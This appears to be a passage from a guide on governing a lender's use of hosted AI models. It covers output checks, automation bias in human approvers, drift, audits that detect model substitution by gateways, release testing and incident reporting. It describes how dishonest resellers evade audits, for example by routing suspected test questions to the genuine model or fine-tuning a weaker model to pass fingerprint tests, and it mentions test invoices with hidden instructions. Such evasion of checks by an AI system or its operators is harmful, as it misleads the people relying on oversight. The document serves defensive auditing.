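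Tracing figures won't detect unsupported words or missing facts. One model in Singh and colleagues' test called a musician an "American country music artist" when the source said only "country music artist". A similar addition in a fraud summary might change "transfer to a relative" to "transfer to an overseas relative". The software can add a fixed list of facts from the alert record, such as the number of earlier alerts and any sanctions-list match, so the analyst sees them even if the model leaves them out.

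Summaries of phone calls need extra care because the best model in the same test got 83.0% of values right on short text but only 23.7% on long meeting transcripts. A bank that summarises customer calls should link each claim to the moment in the recording that supports it, and test the system on calls rather than written complaints.

The software, not the model, should insert the approved wording for required disclosures. If a reply mentions a monthly payment and the law requires the annual percentage rate beside it, the software can detect the payment, look up the rate and add the sentence. If the model generates the disclosure, it may leave out a condition or change the wording from one reply to the next.

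Forbidden advice is the hardest of the three to detect, because people can recommend a product in many ways. A search for "you should invest" would miss "I'd pick the second fund if I were you." The lender can reduce the problem by identifying the subject of the customer's question before the model answers. Questions about choosing investments, hiding income or avoiding a fraud check get a fixed reply and an offer to speak to a qualified person. A model judge can check the remaining replies for advice, since a false alarm only causes a short delay. Someone should also read a random sample of the replies that passed, to find out what the judge misses.

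### Human approval

A person can catch errors that the firm's records don't reveal. Calder's invoice might have the right price, account and order number, but the manager who ordered the printing knows it never arrived. Staff also notice when a supplier's email sounds wrong, and can phone the supplier to check.

People are much worse at spotting errors in advice when those errors are rare. The clearest evidence comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%. *Automation bias* (2012), a review of earlier research by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, found that wrong advice from software made clinicians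 26% more likely to decide wrongly. Payment clerks may behave differently, but they usually have less time per decision than a radiologist and less reason to expect a mistake.

The larger firm's automatic checks make its approvers' job harder in one way, because they leave so few errors to find. About ten of the 19,700 invoices that remain after the checks are wrong, or one in nearly 2,000. A clerk who approves 200 a day would see a wrong one every two weeks, and would probably stop looking carefully long before then.

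The firm can save staff time by sending them fewer invoices to review. Suppose 200 of the lender's 2,000 monthly invoices are above $10,000 and account for $4.5 million of the $10 million it pays. At five minutes each, reviewing those 200 takes about 17 hours, compared with about 167 hours for all of them. The lender would also send staff every invoice that failed a check and every first payment to a new supplier.

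With a fixed threshold, a supplier can avoid review by submitting invoices just below it, such as for $9,900. Limiting the total each supplier can receive in a week without approval makes splitting a bill less useful. Reviewing a random 2% of the small invoices, or 36 a month, would show whether errors are accumulating below the threshold.

A delay gives people time to investigate a doubt. If a supplier's bank details change, the lender can hold payments to the new account for two working days while someone phones the supplier. The hold only helps if someone makes that call. Most invoices are due in 30 days, so the supplier usually loses nothing by waiting. A card company can't hold a purchase for two days, but it can delay a change to the customer's phone number or spending limit.

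Two-person approval helps if the second person checks independently. If each approver catches 60% of errors, two independent approvers let 16% through. If the second mostly trusts the first and catches only 20% of the remaining errors, 32% get through. The second approver should therefore see the original invoice and type in the total before seeing the proposed payment or the first approver's decision. Each approver also needs a separate device and login. In October's attack on LiteLLM, one intruder with two stolen tokens looked like two people.

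The lender can measure its approvers the way it measures its software. Each month, it could add 20 false proposals to the queue and block them in the payment system so that none are paid by mistake. If staff catch 12, the lender should assume a 60% catch rate when it estimates the remaining risk. It can then change the approval screen, such as by showing the invoice beside the extracted figures and removing the green "recommended" label, and see whether the catch rate improves the next month.

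## Detecting model changes and responding to supplier incidents

The lender has tuned its checks to the mistakes its hosted model makes today. A different model would make other mistakes, some of which the checks might miss. If the invoice reader suddenly starts returning credit notes as bills, the lender needs to find out whether the model has changed, and why.

### Four reasons for a different answer

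Some variation in a model's answers is random, because the model usually picks each token partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, but answers can still differ because servers process several customers' requests together. The size of the batch slightly alters the arithmetic, which can reverse the ranking of two almost equally likely tokens. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 identical requests to a large model at temperature zero produced 80 different answers.

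When a model's output changes, an announced update is the easiest cause to identify because the provider gives a date. Providers also make unannounced changes, and sometimes they make mistakes. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that a fault in the software that picks tokens had made Claude give odd answers. The fault appeared only at certain batch sizes, so a customer who repeated a failed request might have received a good answer and assumed the failure was random.

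The remaining cause is model substitution, by the provider or by a gateway. It can affect every request or only a share of them.

A daily test helps to tell these causes apart. Each morning the lender sends the same 100 invoices, including some blurred scans, and compares the extracted fields with the approved answers. If an average of two invoices a day differed during a month without changes, chance alone would produce seven or more about once in 250 days, so seven is a good reason to investigate.

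| Cause | What the lender would probably see | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | The same request gives different answers within minutes, but the daily total stays near two | Hold invoices on which repeated readings disagree |
| Announced update | Errors jump on the date in the notice | Return to the old version and test the new one |
| Unannounced change or fault | Errors jump without notice, or come and go | Send examples to the provider and prepare the fallback |
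| Model substitution by a gateway | The gateway and the provider's own endpoint give different answers | Connect directly and audit the gateway |

### How much identical requests varied in 2025

Khatchadourian and Franco of IBM measured random variation in model output on three financial tasks: answering questions about three American banks' annual reports, writing client summaries in a fixed JSON format, and turning questions into database queries. They ran each combination of model, task and temperature 16 times and calculated how often the output text was identical. These were the results at temperature zero.

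| Model | Annual reports | Client summaries | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56.3% | 87.5% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The study concluded that banks should use models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work. Sixteen runs are enough to show that GPT-OSS-120B varied more than the two small models, but not to measure either precisely. The small models' perfect scores could reflect a true consistency rate as low as 80.6%, and GPT-OSS-120B's 12.5% could reflect a rate anywhere from 3.5% to 36%. The five models also came from five developers, so the study can't separate the effect of size from that of design or serving software. IBM develops Granite, one of the two small models. Newer models may behave differently.

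The consistency score also doesn't measure accuracy, since a model that always reads a blurred 8 as a 3 would score 100%. Variation depended on the task. Raising the temperature slightly left four of the five models' database queries unchanged but made their answers about annual reports less consistent. The lender can therefore expect more variation in its fraud summaries than in short fields copied from an invoice.

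A firm that repeats the test should decide for itself which outputs count as the same. The lender should treat "4,850" and "4850.00" as identical because they lead to the same payment. Khatchadourian and Franco allowed numbers to differ by 5%, which would treat $5,092 as matching a $4,850 invoice.

### Unofficial sellers and the models they serve

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, including in countries where the developers don't offer it. They identified 17, which researchers had used for 187 academic papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 have since closed. The study excluded official cloud channels such as Azure and gateways that disclose their routes, such as OpenRouter, so the results don't show how often a bank's official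 suppliers substitute models. A bank could still reach a shadow API through a careless vendor or developer.

The researchers audited eight models at each of three services, or 24 endpoints. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares an endpoint's answers to set questions with those of known models. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a much smaller Chinese model. In trials with known models, the test wrongly flagged 3% of endpoints that served the advertised model, so false alarms probably explain no more than one or two of the 11 failures. But four of the 11 matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. Cost-cutting can't explain those four, and the test may sometimes confuse closely related models.

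Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 83.82% of the questions in MedQA, a medical benchmark, through Google's API, but only about 37% through the three services. All three endpoints still passed the fingerprint test as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the study could not establish why accuracy was lower.

An endpoint can also fail an identity test but pass a performance test. One service's "GPT-4o mini" had the fingerprint of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Qwen scored almost as well as the real GPT-4o mini on science questions (42.9% against 44.6%) but much worse on competition mathematics (3.3% against 14.4%). A firm should therefore test both the model's identity and its performance on the firm's own work.

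### Three newer audits

Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to detect whether a supplier has changed it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that a hidden instruction usually made a model claim to be Llama. They also trained software to distinguish a model's writing from that of a compressed copy, but it did no better than chance.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) uses obscure facts to identify a model instead. Suppose the official model always gives 1931 as the opening year of a minor railway bridge that opened in 1934. Another model is unlikely to make the same mistake, so the wrong answer helps to identify the official one. The auditor collects at least a hundred such questions through the official API and keeps those that get a stable answer. The auditor then asks the official model these questions again to measure how often its answers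 change, and puts the same questions to the suspect endpoint. KBF flags the endpoint if its answers differ from the stored ones more often than the official model's own variation can explain.

KBF caught all 155 cases in which a model was replaced with one from the same or a lower price tier. It raised no false alarms in 44 tests without a substitution, so its true false-alarm rate under those conditions is probably below 7%. Once the questions were prepared, one audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67. KBF flagged seven of 28 real endpoints at six resellers, and six of those seven were advertised as Claude. A flag means that an endpoint's answers differ from the official model's, but it doesn't identify the cause.

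*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a method for detecting when an API serves a different model from the one it claims to. IRIS requests random numbers, because models generate them in recognisable patterns. One might produce 7 far too often, while another rarely repeats a digit. Before sending any requests to the API being tested, IRIS measures these patterns in the genuine model and likely substitutes, then calculates how many requests the audit needs. When 30% of requests went to another model, an audit of 80 requests detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of audits. The 85% excludes about a fifth of the model pairs, mostly closely related models, that IRIS had marked as hard to distinguish.

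IRIS performed worse when Fang and colleagues added realistic settings, such as a customer-support role. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints in six of 30 tests and missed 12 of 60 model substitutions. They were comparing it with their own method, but a firm should still test any audit on an endpoint it trusts before accusing a supplier.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) requires the advertised model's weights so that the auditor can run the model locally and calculate how unlikely each returned answer would be if that model had written it. Honest hosts use different temperatures and other settings, which shift these likelihoods across the whole batch, so API-TAIL corrects for the shift and counts the answers that are still very unlikely. With 200 requests, its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints, and it caught a 10% substitution at least 69% of the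 time in 13 of 16 test settings. It caught almost none in one of the other settings, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on the developer's own platform. When another company hosted that release, API-TAIL caught it 69% of the time with the same kind of requests.

| Audit | Access the firm needs | Share of substituted requests it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| KBF | The official API and the suspect endpoint | 15% to 55%, depending on the substitute, for a 95% chance of detection |
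| IRIS | A trusted endpoint for the model, samples from likely substitutes and the suspect endpoint | 30%, with an 85% chance in 80 requests |
| API-TAIL | The weights, a machine to run them and the suspect endpoint | 10%, with at least a 69% chance in most settings |

The lender can't use API-TAIL on Provider A's model because the weights are secret, but it could use it to audit a company that hosts an open-weight fallback. KBF and IRIS suit a bank that uses an outside gateway, because the bank can compare the gateway with the provider's own endpoint.

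The lender connects directly to the provider, so it has no official endpoint to compare against other than the one it wants to check. It can instead store the model's answers to KBF's questions on the day it approves a version, then ask the same questions every month. A difference would show that something had changed, but not whether the provider had swapped the model or edited its hidden instructions.

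A dishonest seller can also send suspected test questions to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. The auditor should therefore use fresh questions and mix them with ordinary traffic. Even that may not be enough. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite researchers who fine-tuned a weaker model to pass fingerprint tests.

### How many probes a small share needs

Suppose a gateway sends a random 5% of requests to a cheaper model, and the auditor can recognise every answer from that model. Each test request, or probe, has a 95% chance of reaching the genuine model, so the chance that *n* probes all reach it is 0.95ⁿ. This is 5.1% for 58 probes and 4.8% for 59, so the auditor needs 59 probes for at least a 95% chance of seeing a substituted answer.

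If the auditor can recognise only half of the cheaper model's answers, each probe has a 2.5% chance of revealing the substitution, and the number of probes needed rises to 119.

False alarms further increase the number of probes needed. Suppose 1% of the genuine model's answers also look suspicious. In 119 probes, an honest gateway would have a 70% chance of producing at least one, so a single suspicious answer would prove very little. The auditor could instead send about 380 probes, more than six times the original 59, and flag the gateway only if eight or more answers look suspicious. This would wrongly flag an honest gateway about 4% of the time and still have a 95% chance of catching the dishonest one.

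The number of probes needed also depends on how much the two models resemble each other. Zhang, Zhang and Qin show that if the substitute's answers are distinctive, halving its share of requests roughly doubles the number of probes. In one of their tests, detecting a 10% share took about 32 probes and a 5% share about 64. If the two models answer almost alike, halving the share quadruples the number.

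All these calculations assume that the gateway chooses at random which requests to send to a different model. If it swaps models only during busy hours, 380 probes sent at three in the morning would detect nothing, so the auditor should spread the probes over the working week.

### Releasing a new version

The lender tests each new version on a fixed set of its own cases before that version can affect a payment. It already has 1,000 old invoices with correct answers, and it adds credit notes, both date formats and some invoices with hidden instructions. The lender should hide about 200 of these cases from developers, who may otherwise write a prompt that works only on the test.

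Next, the lender has to set its tolerances before it sees any results. It might allow at most eight misread invoices per 1,000 and no wrong payments that get past the output checks. If it set these limits afterwards, a manager who wants the new version could easily argue that nine errors are close enough to eight.

The old and new versions then read the same invoices. Suppose the old version misreads five and the new one nine, including three that both misread. That leaves two errors made only by the old version and six made only by the new one. If the versions were equally good, a split of six to two or worse against the new one would occur about 14% of the time. The test doesn't prove that the new version is worse, but the result is outside the tolerance, so the lender holds the new version back and looks at the six invoices that only it misread. If four are credit notes, a clearer instruction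 in the prompt may fix most of the problem.

Random variation can affect this comparison, so the lender should run each invoice several times. Khatchadourian and Franco recommend a temperature of zero and a fixed seed, a number that makes random choices repeatable. Some hosted models don't accept all such settings, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues had to omit the unsupported ones for GPT-5.

After a new version passes testing, it runs alongside the old one for a week. Both read real invoices, but only the old version's answers reach the payment queue. Staff review the invoices on which the two disagree, some of which may have layouts missing from the test set. Running both versions roughly doubles the model bill for that week.

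The new version then handles 10% of the invoices, about ten a day. This limited rollout would quickly reveal timeouts or answers that break the schema, but not a rise in errors from 0.5% to 0.9%, which adds one error per 250 invoices, or one every five weeks. The lender has to rely on the earlier comparison to detect that increase.

The lender also needs to be able to roll back to the previous model version. A prompt written for the new version may work badly with the old one, so the lender stores the model version, prompt and schema as one numbered release and switches all three together. Someone on duty should be able to roll back without calling a meeting. Rolling back doesn't correct payments already made, so the log has to record which release read each invoice.

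### When the provider retires the old version

The lender cannot return to the old version once the provider shuts it down. With 30 days' notice, the lender has about 21 working days. Testing, prompt changes and approval take nine days and parallel reading takes five, which leaves seven for the limited rollout. If the first attempt fails, the lender should shorten the rollout rather than the testing, because the rollout detects fewer problems.

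Before the shutdown, the lender should run the old version on the whole test set and save the answers. It should also keep the inputs and answers behind past decisions for as long as the law requires, because it won't be able to run the old model again if a customer disputes a refused loan a year later.

If the new version still fails as the date approaches, the lender can move to its tested fallback or give the new version a narrower task. Suppose it fails only on credit notes, which make up 3% of invoices. Staff could type in the 60 received each month, which would take about six hours, and let the model read the rest.

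### Responding to a compromised supplier

Suppose Provider A emails the lender at 9:00 on a Wednesday to say that an intruder has been inside its systems since Monday morning and may have read or altered customers' requests and the answers to them.

1. Stop the calls. The lender blocks the provider's address on its own network, which also stops programs that people have forgotten. It freezes the payment queue, because some waiting proposals rest on answers from Monday and Tuesday. It also turns off the customer chat and the fraud summaries, which use the same provider's models.
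2. Revoke the keys. This includes every credential the provider could have seen, such as a password that someone left in a prompt. A forgotten key can cause a second incident, as LiteLLM found in October. New keys go only onto machines that the lender has checked.
3. Preserve the logs. The lender copies them to a separate account and suspends automatic deletion. It asks the provider to keep its own records too, because a comparison of the two copies may show which answers someone altered in transit.
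4. Find the affected decisions. The log lists about 190 invoices since Monday. Staff start with those already paid and compare each with the original document, because a bank has a better chance of recovering a payment in the first hours. They then check the previous week, in case the provider has underestimated how long the intruder was there.
5. Switch to the fallback. The lender first confirms that the fallback doesn't depend on the same provider or on a revoked key, then sends it a few test invoices.
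6. Notify regulators, partner banks and any customers or suppliers whose data or money the incident affected.

The lender revokes keys before it copies logs because a thief can use a key at any moment, while the logs will usually still be there ten minutes later. If its own server may be infected, it should disconnect the server from the network and copy the disk before rebuilding it.

Affected payments are easier to find than affected refusals. An underpaid supplier will complain, but an applicant rejected because of an altered answer may never know it was altered. The lender's staff should review every refusal that relied on the model during those days.

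Some firms have to change the order. A card company can't leave purchases unchecked while it searches its logs, so it would switch to the fallback as soon as it stopped the calls. Every firm should also have someone working on notification from the first hour, because the legal deadlines may already be running.

### Reporting deadlines

Suppose a bank that operates in the EU and the United States receives the same email at 9:00 on Wednesday. By 15:00 it has decided that the incident is serious enough to report in both places.

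| Report | Time limit | Latest time in the example |
|---|---|---|
| DORA initial notification | Four hours after the firm classifies the incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after it becomes aware | Wednesday 19:00 |
| DORA intermediate report | 72 hours after the initial notification | Saturday 19:00 |
| DORA final report | One month after the latest intermediate report | About a month later |
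| US notice to the bank's regulator | 36 hours after the bank determines that it must notify | Friday 03:00 |

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025), which is in force, sets DORA's reporting deadlines. A firm that needs more than 24 hours to classify an incident as major must report it within four hours of doing so. Many smaller firms can move a weekend deadline to noon on the next working day, but a bank cannot do this for its first two reports. In the initial notification, the firm mainly has to state what happened, when and how it found out, and which countries are affected. It can leave the root cause for the final report, so it does not need to finish investigating before it sends the notification.

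The European Commission has also proposed a single EU portal for incident reports, to be run by the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to Alston & Bird, the portal would cover reports under DORA, but it was still a proposal in March 2026. Firms shouldn't build their procedures around it until it becomes law.

The American rule, issued by the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, is still in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. The 36-hour limit starts when the bank concludes that a reportable incident has occurred, not when the supplier's email arrives, but the bank must still report as soon as possible. Morrison Foerster's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Long-Awaited Computer Security Incident Notice Rules* explains that the incident must have caused actual harm to a system or its information. The agencies' examples include a widespread outage at the supplier of a bank's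 core platform with no known recovery time. A model that misreads invoices without raising an error fits the rule less clearly, so a bank should ask its lawyers in advance which errors of this kind it would report.

The same rule requires a bank service provider to tell affected banks as soon as possible when a security incident has seriously disrupted its service for four hours or more, or probably will. A model provider might not count as a bank service provider, which is another reason to have an incident clause in the contract. The provider notifies a contact the bank has chosen. If the bank hasn't chosen one, the notice goes to the chief executive and the chief information officer, according to OCC (2021) guidance. An address that staff monitor at night would be more useful than that default.

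Britain's FCA said on 19 October 2026 that it will extend its existing rules on major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses, The Legal 500 reports. The start date and the definition of a near-miss are not yet clear. A near-miss might be a payment with an altered account number that the lender's output check stops. The American rule probably wouldn't require a report of this case because it caused no harm. British firms should start recording such cases now, with the time, the model version and the check that caught the error, because they may be unable to reconstruct these details later.
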